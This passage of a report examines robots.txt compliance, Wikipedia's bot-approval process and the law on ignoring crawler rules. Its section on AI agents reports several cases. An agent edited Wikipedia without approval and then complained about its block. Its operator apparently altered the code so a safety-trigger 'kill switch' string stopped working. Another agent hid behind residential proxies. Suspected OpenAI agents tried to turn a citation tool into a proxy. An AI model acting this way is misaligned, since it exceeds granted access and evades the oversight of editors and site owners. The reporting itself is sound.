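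Crawlers that comply have since lost access to more sites. Elbeyoglu found GPTBot disallowed in 21.5% of the robots.txt files scanned in November 2026. The two samples differ, so the increase is smaller than it looks, but refusals are also more common on the sites developers most want. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites disallowed 15.5 AI user agents on average and misinformation sites fewer than one. A crawler that obeys every rule therefore collects a worse selection of news than one that obeys none. Its developer can pay for the better articles or do without them, and smaller developers may not be able to pay. Compliance in 2024 and 2025 is only modest evidence of what operators will do now that complying means giving up more.

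### Archivists who refuse on principle

Some organisations openly ignore robots.txt for reasons other than profit. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps copies of old web pages in its Wayback Machine. In 2017 Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, announced that the Archive had stopped consulting robots.txt on American government and military sites and planned to do the same more widely. He argued that site owners write these files with search engines in mind, so the rules often don't suit an archive. For instance, an owner may disallow duplicate pages or large files to tidy up search results, but an archive needs them to show the site as it was.

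Expired domains caused a worse problem, because the Archive used to apply a site's current robots.txt to old copies of the site. When a business closed and a domain dealer bought its web address, the dealer often posted a robots.txt file that disallowed everything, and years of the previous owner's pages disappeared from the Wayback Machine.

Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies websites about to shut down, ignores robots.txt altogether. Its wiki calls the file "a suicide note". The group argues that robots.txt was a stopgap for the weak servers of the 1990s, and that its main effect now is to leave nobody with a copy when a site fails. It says people who don't want others to have their data shouldn't put it online.

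The archivists' argument for ignoring robots.txt is strong when a site is closing, because a crawler that obeys a forgotten line from 2009 may miss its last chance to save the pages, and there may be nobody left to ask. The argument is weaker when someone wants their old blog forgotten, or when an artist has disallowed every crawler to keep drawings out of training sets. Archivists and AI companies have different purposes, but both can access a public copy. The Internet Archive does at least accept removal requests by email, so an owner who objects can explain why to someone who can remove the pages.

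## Making compliance a condition of approval

To run an editing bot on the English Wikipedia, an operator needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group, whose members are volunteers with programming and editing experience. The group can refuse a request or approve it on conditions, such as obeying the nobots tag. Archive Team, by contrast, can openly ignore robots.txt because it needs nobody's permission to download a public page.

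The procedure also lets other editors know who runs a bot and what its task is, which a website's owner rarely knows about a crawler. Editors can watch the bot in a trial before it runs freely, and any administrator can block it if it later does something outside that task. Wikipedia's bot policy sets a high standard because bots can edit far faster than people, get less scrutiny for each edit and can cause severe disruption when they go wrong.

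### How a bot gets approved

Suppose an editor wants to run a bot that leaves a message for anyone who uploads a picture without a licence. Under the policy as it stood in May 2024, the request goes through these steps:

1. The editor creates a separate account for the bot, normally with a name ending in "Bot", and puts their own username on its user page. The bot may edit only while logged in to that account.
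2. On a public page, the editor states exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person will supervise it. The editor also links to discussions that show support for the task. The form has a field labelled "Exclusion compliant (Yes/No)" for whether the bot obeys the nobots tag.
3. Other editors and members of the approvals group ask questions. They often ask the operator to post a notice where the people affected by the bot will see it.
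4. A member of the group usually approves a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes, and the group can extend the trial if problems come up.
5. The group approves or declines the task. It can skip the trial if the task is simple and uncontroversial, or if it is one that the group commonly declines.
6. A bureaucrat, an editor with the power to change certain account rights, gives the account the bot flag. The flag lifts some of the software's limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.

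Fewer people see a bot's edits once it has the flag, so mistakes missed in the trial can go unnoticed for longer. HagermanBot was approved in about a day with only one other person taking part, and the dispute began afterwards. According to the 2024 policy, agreement among a few people on a page with little activity has often caused controversy later.

Approval covers only the task in the request. An operator who also wants the bot to welcome new editors usually has to make a second request. The policy quotes the editor Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle them to run anybody over. The group can revoke approval if an operator abuses it, and administrators then block the bot.

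The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage. They must also answer questions promptly and politely, and they can't make people send an email or register on another site to complain. A bot's user page has a standard request for administrators to block the bot if it malfunctions or causes harm.

A bot loses its approval, after a week's notice, once both it and its operator have been inactive for two years. This rule doesn't cover a bot that keeps running after its operator has left. The operator is no longer there to answer complaints, as required, but other editors may not notice until something goes wrong.

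### Must an approved bot obey the tag?

Approved bots don't necessarily have to obey the nobots tag, though its early history suggests that they all do. The approvals group made the tag a condition for PocKleanBot and asked AzaBot's author to support it. In a chapter for Lovink and Tkacz, Geiger describes the opt-out as the compromise on which relations between bots and people have been based ever since.

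The written policy demands less. It sorts what it wants from operators into duties and suggestions, and it puts the tag among the suggestions:

| What the operator does | Status in the May 2024 policy |
|---|---|
| Gets approval for each task | Required |
| Uses a separate account that names the operator | Required |
| Answers questions and complaints | Required |
| Makes the bot check that it is logged in before it edits | Required of new bots, and of any bot that has edited while logged out |
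| Lets people opt out of non-critical messages | Encouraged for bots that deliver notices and newsletters |
| Makes the bot obey `{{bots}}` | Something operators "may wish to" do |
| Publishes the source code | Encouraged |

As of May 2024, the policy required no class of bot to obey the tag, not even bots that deliver newsletters. The wording was deliberate, since the same list of "configuration tips" that includes the tag also states that new bots "are required" to have the login check. Wiktenauer, a wiki about historical European martial arts, has a copy of the tag's documentation with equally mild wording, in which bots that leave messages on talk pages are "encouraged" to let people refuse particular types of message.

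The approvals group can still require a particular bot to obey the tag. That requirement is then a term of the bot's approval and binds only its operator. Geiger's account describes the custom well, but the custom has never needed a general rule.

### The attempt to make opt-outs compulsory

Wikipedia's bot policy nearly gained such a rule in the spring of 2008. The discussion is in *Bot policy/Archive 22*, an archive of the policy's talk page. On 7 May an editor called Gimmetrow listed the changes in a draft of a new policy. One would have required every bot to let people opt out of messages on their talk pages. Gimmetrow asked whether this needed to be a requirement, and thought it might go under configuration tips instead.

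Another editor, Locke Cole, said it did. Gimmetrow preferred to require opt-outs in specific cases. Many bots already offered one because AutoWikiBrowser obeyed the tag, and a general rule could cause problems for older bots. Locke Cole expected the rule to affect too few existing bots to be a great burden, and saw no reason to exempt any bot, new or old.

Old bots are a bigger problem than Locke Cole allowed. Somebody has to add the check to the code, and the operator may have lost interest or left. If the bot does useful work, editors have to choose between losing it and not enforcing their own rule. Later that month, people on the same page discussed withdrawing approval from bots whose operators didn't update a public list of current bots. An editor called Mr.Z-man doubted that anyone would get agreement to block a helpful bot because its operator hadn't filled out the right forms. A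 bot that lacked an opt-out but annoyed nobody would probably have avoided a block too.

The two editors also disagreed about who could create such a duty. Gimmetrow asked whether Locke Cole would feel bound by a requirement that "two people at some obscure page" had written into policy. Locke Cole replied that by this logic the Bot Approvals Group had no mandate either. On 9 May, an editor called Monobi had already proposed abolishing the group because the community had never ratified it, and Locke Cole had agreed.

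Gimmetrow answered that founding the group hadn't changed much for operators, who already needed approval from somebody. A compulsory opt-out, though, would be a new burden. Gimmetrow had the better argument. Locke Cole was probably right that most editors wanted opt-outs, but offered only an impression from an earlier dispute as evidence, and the operators who would have to do the work hadn't agreed.

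Betacommand, a bot operator, objected to the tag itself, calling it "a very very bad system which most operators will not follow". He said editors had already rejected it as policy several times. Locke Cole replied that the proposal was for opt-outs in general, by whatever method the operator chose.

Letting operators choose the opt-out method could have brought back the separate lists that the single tag had replaced. But an operator who keeps a list can fit it to the bot's job and keep delivering urgent notices, which a plain `{{nobots}}` would stop. The 2024 policy leaves the method to the operator and encourages opt-outs only from "non-critical messages", so bots can still deliver urgent ones. This guidance appears under configuration tips, where Gimmetrow had suggested putting it.

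### When "No" is a reasonable answer

Betacommand's prediction seems to have been wrong. In March 2025, Wikipedia had 214 exclusion-compliant bots and 292 accounts with the bot flag, according to its information page on bots. If all the compliant bots had the flag, 73% of flagged accounts were compliant.

The true share could be lower, because some of the more than 400 former bots also mentioned on the page may still be in the category of compliant ones. If, say, 50 of the 214 had retired, 164 of the 292 flagged bots (56%) would comply. That would still be a majority, even though no general rule required their operators to comply. Much of this compliance is probably due to toolkits that check for the tag by default.

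The operators of the other bots may have good reasons for not complying. ClueBot NG undoes vandalism, and according to the information page, such bots need to be able to edit every article. If an anti-vandalism bot obeyed the tag, a vandal could add `{{nobots}}` to an article to stop the bot from undoing the vandalism there.

Compliance with the nobots tag hardly matters for some bots. ST47ProxyBot's main job is to block network addresses that people use to hide where they are editing from, which doesn't involve editing pages. A bot that only updates its own report page wouldn't need the tag either, because an editor who wants it to stop can ask the operator.

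A bot that leaves messages about unlicensed pictures, like the one in the earlier example, is harder to judge. Its operator could answer "No" because uploaders need to know that their pictures may be deleted. The approvals group could accept that, or ask for a "Yes" because the tag's documentation lets people refuse notices about missing licences.

A "Yes" on the form is also only the operator's claim. If the operator has published the code, a member of the group can read how it checks for the tag. Otherwise the trial is the main evidence, and a trial of a few dozen edits may never reach a tagged page. A careful reviewer could tag a test page and see whether the bot skips it. The reviewer would need to try more than a plain `{{nobots}}`, since a bot built on mwbot 0.7.1 would pass that test and still mishandle the `allow` parameter.

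### Approval outside Wikipedia

Smaller wikis can take a more relaxed view because their editors know the few people who run bots. *Template:Bots/Doc* on UESPWiki, a wiki about the Elder Scrolls video games, says that obeying the tag is "entirely voluntary" and lists the bots that do. The only bot listed, HotnBOThered, checks for the tag only when replacing templates, and reads only the settings that exclude bots. It may therefore still edit a page tagged `{{Bots|allow=NepheleBot}}`.

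The short list lets editors see what the tag will do before they rely on it. English Wikipedia's form has a single "Yes" or "No" for each request, so it can't record that a bot obeys `deny` but ignores `allow`.

Crawlers mostly fall outside the approval system, even on Wikipedia. In August 2008 an editor called SharkD asked on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page whether a program that only reads the wiki needs permission. Someone answered yes, then asked how anyone would find out (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008). The 2024 policy is narrower, requiring approval for bots that take logged actions, such as editing pages, uploading files or creating accounts. A program that only reads takes no logged actions. However, the policy forbids bots from downloading large parts of Wikipedia page by page, and directs their operators to ready-made copies of the database instead.

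Crawlers are subject to other rules, and their operators do not have to apply for approval. In slides for a meeting of internet researchers, the Wikimedia Foundation says it wants companies to follow its terms of use, its robots.txt, and its policies on user agents, robots and its API. An editing bot's operator gives identifying information in the request for approval, but a crawler's operator can start without telling anyone, so the Foundation has to work out who is behind the traffic after it arrives.

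Cloudflare's list of verified bots, from which it removed Perplexity, is the nearest thing to an approval system for crawlers. Cloudflare decides alone which bots to list, whereas on Wikipedia the request, the objections and the decision are all public, and any editor can take part. Cloudflare's decisions apply much more widely than those of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, but the people whose sites are affected have less say in them.

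### AI agents that never applied

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several more. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then replied that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. An editor blocked the account, and the news site ForkLog reports that this was for breaking the rule against unregistered bots.

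A post on the agent's own blog, quoted by the technology site Gizmodo, contains a concession that the block was fair, because the agent had made many edits without applying for approval. The post also includes the complaint that the edits were accurate and that the agent had been editing "for weeks", which doesn't fit The Wikipedian's dates. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a similar defence, that the articles cited verifiable sources. By Headbomb's comparison, this is like pointing to good driving when a police officer asks for a licence.

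Editors had been arguing since mid-February about whether Wikipedia was ready for agents. Some thought the rules on bot-like editing already covered them, while others objected that those rules focus on speed and volume, and an agent can work at a person's pace. TomWikiAssist chose its articles and saved its changes without human approval, according to Gizmodo, so it was a bot under the 2024 definition, however slowly it edited. But a slow agent attracts less attention than a fast bot, and editors can't apply the rule to an account they haven't noticed.

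Finding the operator caused another problem. After the block, an editor asked what the agent was for, and its reply included the full name of the person said to run it. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing people's real identities, and nobody could tell whether the name was correct. The approval procedure avoids this because it links the bot to another Wikipedia account, through which editors can complain to the operator and hold them responsible without learning their name.

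Editors also tried to stop the agent with a string of characters that sets off safety features in Claude. The string worked the first time but had no effect when another editor used it about a week later, and the agent posted a complaint about that editor's conduct on its talk page. The editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

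This "kill switch" had the same weakness as the nobots tag, since the operator could change the program so that it no longer responded. The account block didn't depend on the program, and it kept the agent out of articles throughout. A blocked account can normally still write on its own talk page, but an administrator then took away that permission too, and the agent could continue only on other sites.

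Operators of agents like this have little reason to apply for approval. The 2024 policy bars unsupervised bots from making changes that need human judgement, such as correcting spelling, except in special cases. Writing whole articles takes far more judgement. Wikipedia's editors tightened the rules further in March 2026, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. People may now use a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. An agent that writes articles unsupervised can't meet those conditions, so an honest application would almost certainly fail.

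Agents could still do narrower jobs. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, says in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that models aren't trustworthy enough to edit directly but could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. An agent that posted such alerts on article talk pages would need approval, and might get it. If it listed them only on its own user pages, it wouldn't need approval, because the 2024 policy exempts harmless bots that stay in their own or their operator's user space.

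TomWikiAssist was easy to deal with because it answered truthfully when editors asked what it was. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It used residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from people's homes. Administrators were able to block it too, but only because its writing was recognisably AI-generated. An operator who expects a refusal has good reason to make the next agent harder to recognise.

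Some operators don't hide their agents but think the rule is meant for others. Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source programmers, lets bots join a channel only with permission from the people who run it. According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), people kept connecting OpenClaw and other agents anyway, and several wrote emails suggesting they believed the policy didn't cover their software. Attendees discussed adding clearer wording, which might persuade these people. It would help less on Wikipedia, where clearer rules would make it more obvious that an article-writing agent has no chance of approval.

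Large companies can skip the procedure too. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Wikimedia lets bots edit if their operators disclose them and get the community's approval, and Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that neither had happened. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's questions.

Most of the edits were minor. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that general readers couldn't see the pages and that almost all the edits were tests. On the English Wikipedia, a handful of test edits in a sandbox wouldn't have needed approval under the 2024 policy. In a few more serious edits, the Foundation thinks the agents were trying to turn a citation tool into a proxy, so that Wikimedia's servers would fetch data from other sites for them. No approvals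 group would have allowed that, and a nobots tag wouldn't have prevented it.

The agents read far more than they edited. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), they crawled millions of pages and made millions of automated requests, mostly to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, its media library. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's search service, which the Foundation says may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Most of this activity fell outside the approvals group's remit because reading leaves no logged action.

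The Foundation looked for OpenAI's agents only after other organisations had reported them on their own sites, and it said it was worried about the work involved in uncovering the activity. Volunteers had caught TomWikiAssist within days because somebody checks every new article, but few people read sandboxes. An editor can look up the operator and task of a bot with an approved request in a minute. The Foundation had to investigate to find out whose agents these were, and it still has only a belief about the answer, not confirmation.

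## When ignoring a rule has legal consequences

A site owner who can't block a bot may still be able to sue its operator. Neither American nor European law imposes a general duty to obey robots.txt, so the owner has to show that the operator broke some other law, and can use the file as evidence. American courts have rarely considered such evidence. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, reports that a search of the Westlaw legal database found only 17 cases mentioning robots.txt or robot exclusion, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether the instructions are binding.

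| Legal route | What someone has to show | What robots.txt can add |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass | The operator used the owner's servers without permission and caused harm | Notice that bots weren't welcome |
| Contract | The operator accepted the owner's terms | Notice of the terms, or perhaps the terms themselves |
| Copyright | The operator copied protected work without a licence or an exception | Evidence that there was no licence; in the EU, possibly the loss of an exception |
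| Circumvention | The operator got around a measure that controls access | Very little, unless a server enforces the file |
| EU regulation of AI | The developer of a general-purpose model lacks a proper copyright policy | A refusal that the policy has to respect |

### Using someone else's servers

Trespass to chattels is an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. eBay used it against Bidder's Edge, whose website let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. In 1999 eBay let Bidder's Edge crawl its site for 90 days while they negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query the site only when a user searched for something, while Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl it continually and keep its own database.

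When the talks failed, Bidder's Edge agreed to eBay's request to stop listing its auctions, but it started again in November because its competitors were listing them. eBay blocked 169 network addresses. Bidder's Edge then used rotating proxy servers, which hid where the requests came from.

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay until the trial. He rejected the company's argument that nobody can trespass on a public website, because eBay's servers are private property that the public may use on conditions, and eBay "explicitly notifies automated visitors that their access is not permitted". Robots.txt was one of several such notices, along with a phone call, a letter and eBay's blocks on the crawler. The notices mattered because it wasn't clear that Bidder's Edge had accepted eBay's user agreement. The company also knew what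 robots.txt was for, since one of its co-founders had discussed the expectation that well-behaved robots check the file in a 1997 email exchange.

eBay's evidence of harm was weaker. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, which by eBay's own estimate was at most 1.53% of the total, and eBay couldn't point to any outage or extra cost. Whyte held that taking even a little of eBay's capacity was enough, and worried that other companies would start crawling too if he allowed it.

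Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court held that this kind of trespass requires damage to a computer system or impairment of how it works. A site owner therefore can't rely on winning against a crawler that adds 1% to the server's load. The Wikimedia Foundation might have a better case if it could prove that OpenAI's agents contributed to the outage in May.

American anti-hacking law hasn't been much help to site owners either. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) discusses the long dispute in which hiQ, a data company, scraped LinkedIn despite its robots.txt. A federal appeals court sided with hiQ on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but suggested that companies in LinkedIn's position could try trespass, copyright or contract claims.

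### Is robots.txt a lock?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The copyright owner has to prove that there was such a measure and that the defendant circumvented it. One court has held that a robots.txt file was such a measure, in unusual circumstances.

In June 2003 Healthcare Advocates, a company that helps patients deal with healthcare providers, sued a competitor. About two weeks later, it added a robots.txt file to its website. The competitor's lawyers, the Harding firm, then looked up old versions of the site in the Wayback Machine. At the time, the Internet Archive applied a site's current robots.txt to its saved copies, so the lawyers should have seen only a message that the owner had blocked the pages. But two of the Archive's servers were malfunctioning and delivered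 many of the blocked pages. Healthcare Advocates sued the lawyers, calling this "hacking".

In *Healthcare Advocates, Inc. v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey*, Kelly (2007) held that the robots.txt file did control access "in this situation". When the Internet Archive's servers worked properly, they blocked access to the saved pages for everyone until the site's owner removed the file. The judge warned against reading this as a ruling about robots.txt in general.

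The lawyers still won. They had requested pages with an ordinary browser, and the servers had sent them. Although the lawyers knew that some pages were blocked, Kelly held that "lack of permission is not circumvention" and that circumvention requires an act that disables or gets past the measure.

The publisher Ziff Davis relied on *Harding* in a circumvention claim against OpenAI. It alleged that GPTBot had copied articles from its more than 45 publications and brands, including CNET, IGN and Mashable, despite robots.txt files that disallowed this. On 15 December 2025 Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed the claim. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn, and added that disregarding the file wouldn't amount to circumvention even if it had been an access control. He distinguished *Harding*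 because the file in that case would have prevented a person from seeing the page.

The two rulings are consistent. In *Harding*, the Archive's servers enforced the file and visitors could not ignore it, so it worked as a setting for an access control. In the Ziff Davis case, the file took effect only if the program it was meant to stop followed it.

Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint to allege that OpenAI's staff had found that obeying robots.txt hindered their work, and that the company had then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Stein refused the amendment three days after the first ruling. He wrote that even if these allegations were true, the file would have no effect unless the bot's creator chose to obey it. He therefore did not have to decide whether they were. GPTBot obeyed robots.txt in both of the experiments with server logs, but those covered only three sites.

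The rest of the lawsuit continues, including Ziff Davis's claims that OpenAI infringed its copyright by training on the articles and reproducing them. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September in this and several related cases, OpenAI asked the court to rule without a trial.

Site owners have a better chance in court with a barrier that the server enforces. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises a case about SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep bots out of its search results with CAPTCHAs and other challenges. Reddit alleged that SerpApi sold a tool that got past SearchGuard with proxies and fake user agents, and that Perplexity used the tool to collect excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's results.

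The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person may read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. It let most of Reddit's circumvention claims proceed but hasn't yet decided whether they are true. Another court had dismissed Google's own claims against SerpApi because Google hadn't alleged enough about the terms of its licences. A circumvention claim therefore requires both a barrier and the copyright holders' authorisation of it.

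These rulings give American publishers a legal reason to put their pages behind challenges instead of relying on a Disallow line. Goldman points out that Stein's ruling covers only circumvention and leaves open how robots.txt affects trespass and anti-hacking claims. But he expects scrapers to cite the comparison of robots.txt to a lawn sign in those cases too.

### A missing rule is not a licence

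An operator accused of copyright infringement can answer that the owner gave permission. Meltwater, a monitoring service, crawled news sites and sold excerpts of articles to its subscribers. When the Associated Press (AP) sued, the company argued that the newspapers that publish AP stories hadn't disallowed crawlers in robots.txt, and that AP had therefore given Meltwater an implied licence.

In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), Judge Denise Cote rejected this argument for several reasons:

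- It would make copyright holders responsible for preventing unauthorised copying, when the copier should have to show that it had permission.
- A missing file doesn't show that the two sides agreed on anything. Meltwater had no evidence that robots.txt could even express which uses an owner allows.
- AP sells licences to crawl its stories, so each newspaper would have to update its file whenever AP's list of customers changed.
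- Sites worried about copying would have to turn crawlers away, which would make the web less open.

Meltwater also reserved the right to ignore robots.txt rules that named its crawler. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rules news clipping service infringed Associated Press' copyright*, Judge Cote held that Meltwater had infringed AP's copyright and couldn't rely on fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying.

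Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* called the ruling on robots.txt worrying for search engines, which also copy pages without asking. Cote had partly answered this objection by explaining that a search engine doesn't need a licence if its copying is fair use, whether or not the site has a robots.txt file. The ruling still leaves search engines more dependent on fair use, which courts judge case by case.

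Chang and He draw a different conclusion from an earlier case, *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a court found an implied licence. They argue that courts implicitly expect site owners who don't want to grant such a licence to refuse crawlers in robots.txt. But *Field* was mainly about a tag that tells search engines not to show saved copies of a page. The author in that case knew that Google would honour the tag and chose not to use it. ArtStation users can't edit robots.txt, so they haven't made a similar choice.

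Posting a refusal in robots.txt can still help the site's owner. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* says the file can be "powerful evidence" that no implied licence exists. The file doesn't settle whether a use is fair, though, because fair use doesn't require permission.

### Could the file be a contract?

Chang and He think that robots.txt can be a contract in some circumstances. On their account, the owner makes an offer by posting the file, and the operator accepts it by sending a bot to read the file and then fetch pages. Each side gets something of value, since the operator gets the pages and the owner may get visitors. Nobody has to click "I agree". They cite *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), in which an American appeals court held that a company can accept terms by taking a benefit while knowing the conditions attached.

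This argument works best for a site that allows some crawling on stated conditions. The New York Times, for example, has put terms of service and prohibited uses in the comments of its robots.txt file. The argument is harder to apply to `Disallow: /`, which offers the bot nothing to accept. An AI company that sends the site no visitors may give the owner nothing in return, although Chang and He reply that the pages themselves have value.

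The theory also has the awkward consequence of giving operators a reason not to read robots.txt. Bytespider's operator would have accepted the contract and broken it, because its bot read the file and took pages anyway. An operator whose bot never requests the file could say that it didn't know the terms.

Other scholars are more doubtful. Chang and He's survey of the literature cites three of them. Boonk and colleagues argued in 2005 that owners should put exclusions in their terms of service instead of in robots.txt. Ippolito and Yu warn against enforcing robots.txt by law. Jasiewicz, in *Copyright Protection in an Opt-Out World* (2013), wanted courts to consider the file when deciding whether a news aggregator has an implied licence, but found it unclear whether the file could be a contract. Frankfurt Kurnit advises owners to state in their terms of service that nobody may access the site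 in ways that robots.txt disallows. The owner would still have to show that the bot's operator accepted those terms.

### The European opt-out

A machine-readable refusal has a much clearer legal role in the EU. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works to which they have lawful access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving this use, and for online works they should do so by machine-readable means. Article 4 does not cover copying for mining despite a valid reservation, so the copying is an infringement unless another exception applies.

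Article 3 is one such exception. It lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes, and rightsholders can't opt out of it.

The directive doesn't specify which formats count as machine-readable. Its preamble lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions, which are usually ordinary prose, as examples. Courts have disagreed about whether prose is enough. The best-known case is about a single photograph.

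### Kneschke v. LAION

In 2021 LAION, a German non-profit association, built a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, LAION took the links and descriptions from an existing American dataset. It then downloaded each image and used software to check whether the description matched. It kept the links and descriptions of the images that passed, but not the images themselves.

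One of the downloads was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. Under the agency's terms, visitors could not "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site. Kneschke sued LAION for copying the photograph.

He lost twice in Hamburg, but the two courts disagreed about the agency's terms:

| Court | Date | Did the agency's terms reserve mining? | Why LAION won |
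|---|---|---|---|
| Regional court | September 2024 | Probably | The research exception |
| Higher regional court | December 2025 | No, because they weren't shown to be machine-readable in 2021 | The general mining exception and the research exception |

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the first court indicated that terms in ordinary language can be machine-readable. The appeal court judged the terms by the technology of 2021, and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could interpret them then. Language models can now read prose easily, so the same terms might count as a valid reservation of rights against a company that copies a page today.

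The agency's terms didn't mention mining, but CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that the appeal court read their general ban on automated access as covering what LAION did, so the reservation failed only because of its format. By the same reasoning, a Disallow line for all crawlers might count as a reservation, since it also forbids automated access and software could certainly read it in 2021, but the court didn't have to decide that. A line naming only GPTBot would be weaker evidence of a reservation against other companies.

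Courts elsewhere have also disagreed on whether a site can opt out in ordinary prose. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares two rulings. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation of rights. A year later, a Danish court accepted a scraping ban in a site policy published as an ordinary web page.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the court will rule on 17 December. The ruling may not settle what counts as machine-readable, because the court could decide in LAION's favour based on the research exception alone.

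A Munich court's ruling in November 2025 raised the possibility that rightsholders don't always need to opt out. The case was a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. According to the summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the mining exception covers copies made while building a training dataset, but not those made while training the model. If that view is upheld on appeal, a songwriter who never opted out could still object when a model memorises a song.

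### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including reservations under Article 4. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

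Companies that sign the code's copyright chapter promise that the crawlers they use to gather training data will read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 describes it. They also promise to respect other machine-readable rights reservations that are widely adopted or approved by a standards body, and not to circumvent access controls such as paywalls.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no promise about robots.txt. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that their policies are adequate.

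The commitment covers crawlers that a company runs, or has someone run for it, to collect data for mining and training. It probably doesn't cover ChatGPT-User fetching a page to answer a question, and it doesn't stop a signatory from using a dataset that somebody else has compiled. Site owners can't enforce the commitment themselves. They can complain to the company, which must name a contact for complaints, but only regulators can impose fines under the Act.

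### Should courts enforce robots.txt?

People who want courts to enforce robots.txt argue that an operator who reads a clear refusal and fetches the page anyway knows that the owner objects. Chang and He add that existing trespass law deals poorly with scraping that does no measurable damage to a server. They propose using negligence law, under which operators would owe site owners a duty of care.

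One good argument against treating a missing robots.txt file as a refusal is that the web has always been open by default, and that search engines couldn't have developed if they had needed everyone's permission. But this argument doesn't justify ignoring a refusal that a site's owner has posted.

A stronger objection is that robots.txt was never meant to be a legal document. Many files also contain mistakes or a hosting company's defaults, so a court that treated every Disallow line as binding would often enforce rules the site's owner never chose.

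Making robots.txt legally enforceable could also hurt researchers and archivists, since rules against AI crawlers often block them too. *Harding* shows how a site owner could use an enforceable file against opponents in court. Healthcare Advocates posted its robots.txt two weeks after its own lawsuit began, and its old pages turned out to be useful to the opposing lawyers. If the Archive's servers had worked, the company could have kept those lawyers from seeing its past public statements in the Wayback Machine.

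The European approach avoids some of these problems. A reservation applies only to mining copyrighted works, and research organisations can ignore it. But the approach still gives legal effect to defaults that owners didn't choose.

### What a site owner would have to prove

Suppose a newspaper finds that a bot has taken thousands of disallowed articles. Whichever legal route it chooses, it will probably need to show most of the following:

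1. The rule was in its robots.txt file on the day of the visit.
2. The bot belonged to the company it is suing.
3. The company knew about the rule.
4. The bot copied protected work, harmed the server or got around a real barrier.

Owners often lack the records to prove the first point. The president of Healthcare Advocates couldn't remember whether he had posted the file on 7 or 8 July. Meltwater objected that AP hadn't shown which terms of use were on its licensees' sites when the articles were copied. An owner should therefore keep a dated copy of every version of robots.txt. Server logs can help with the third point, because they show whether the bot requested the file before it took the articles.

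Proving harm can be difficult even when no one disputes that the bot visited the site. eBay estimated its damages over ten months at $45,323 to $61,804, but Judge Whyte found the calculation flawed because it assigned Bidder's Edge a share of eBay's general costs instead of measuring the extra costs caused by the crawling.

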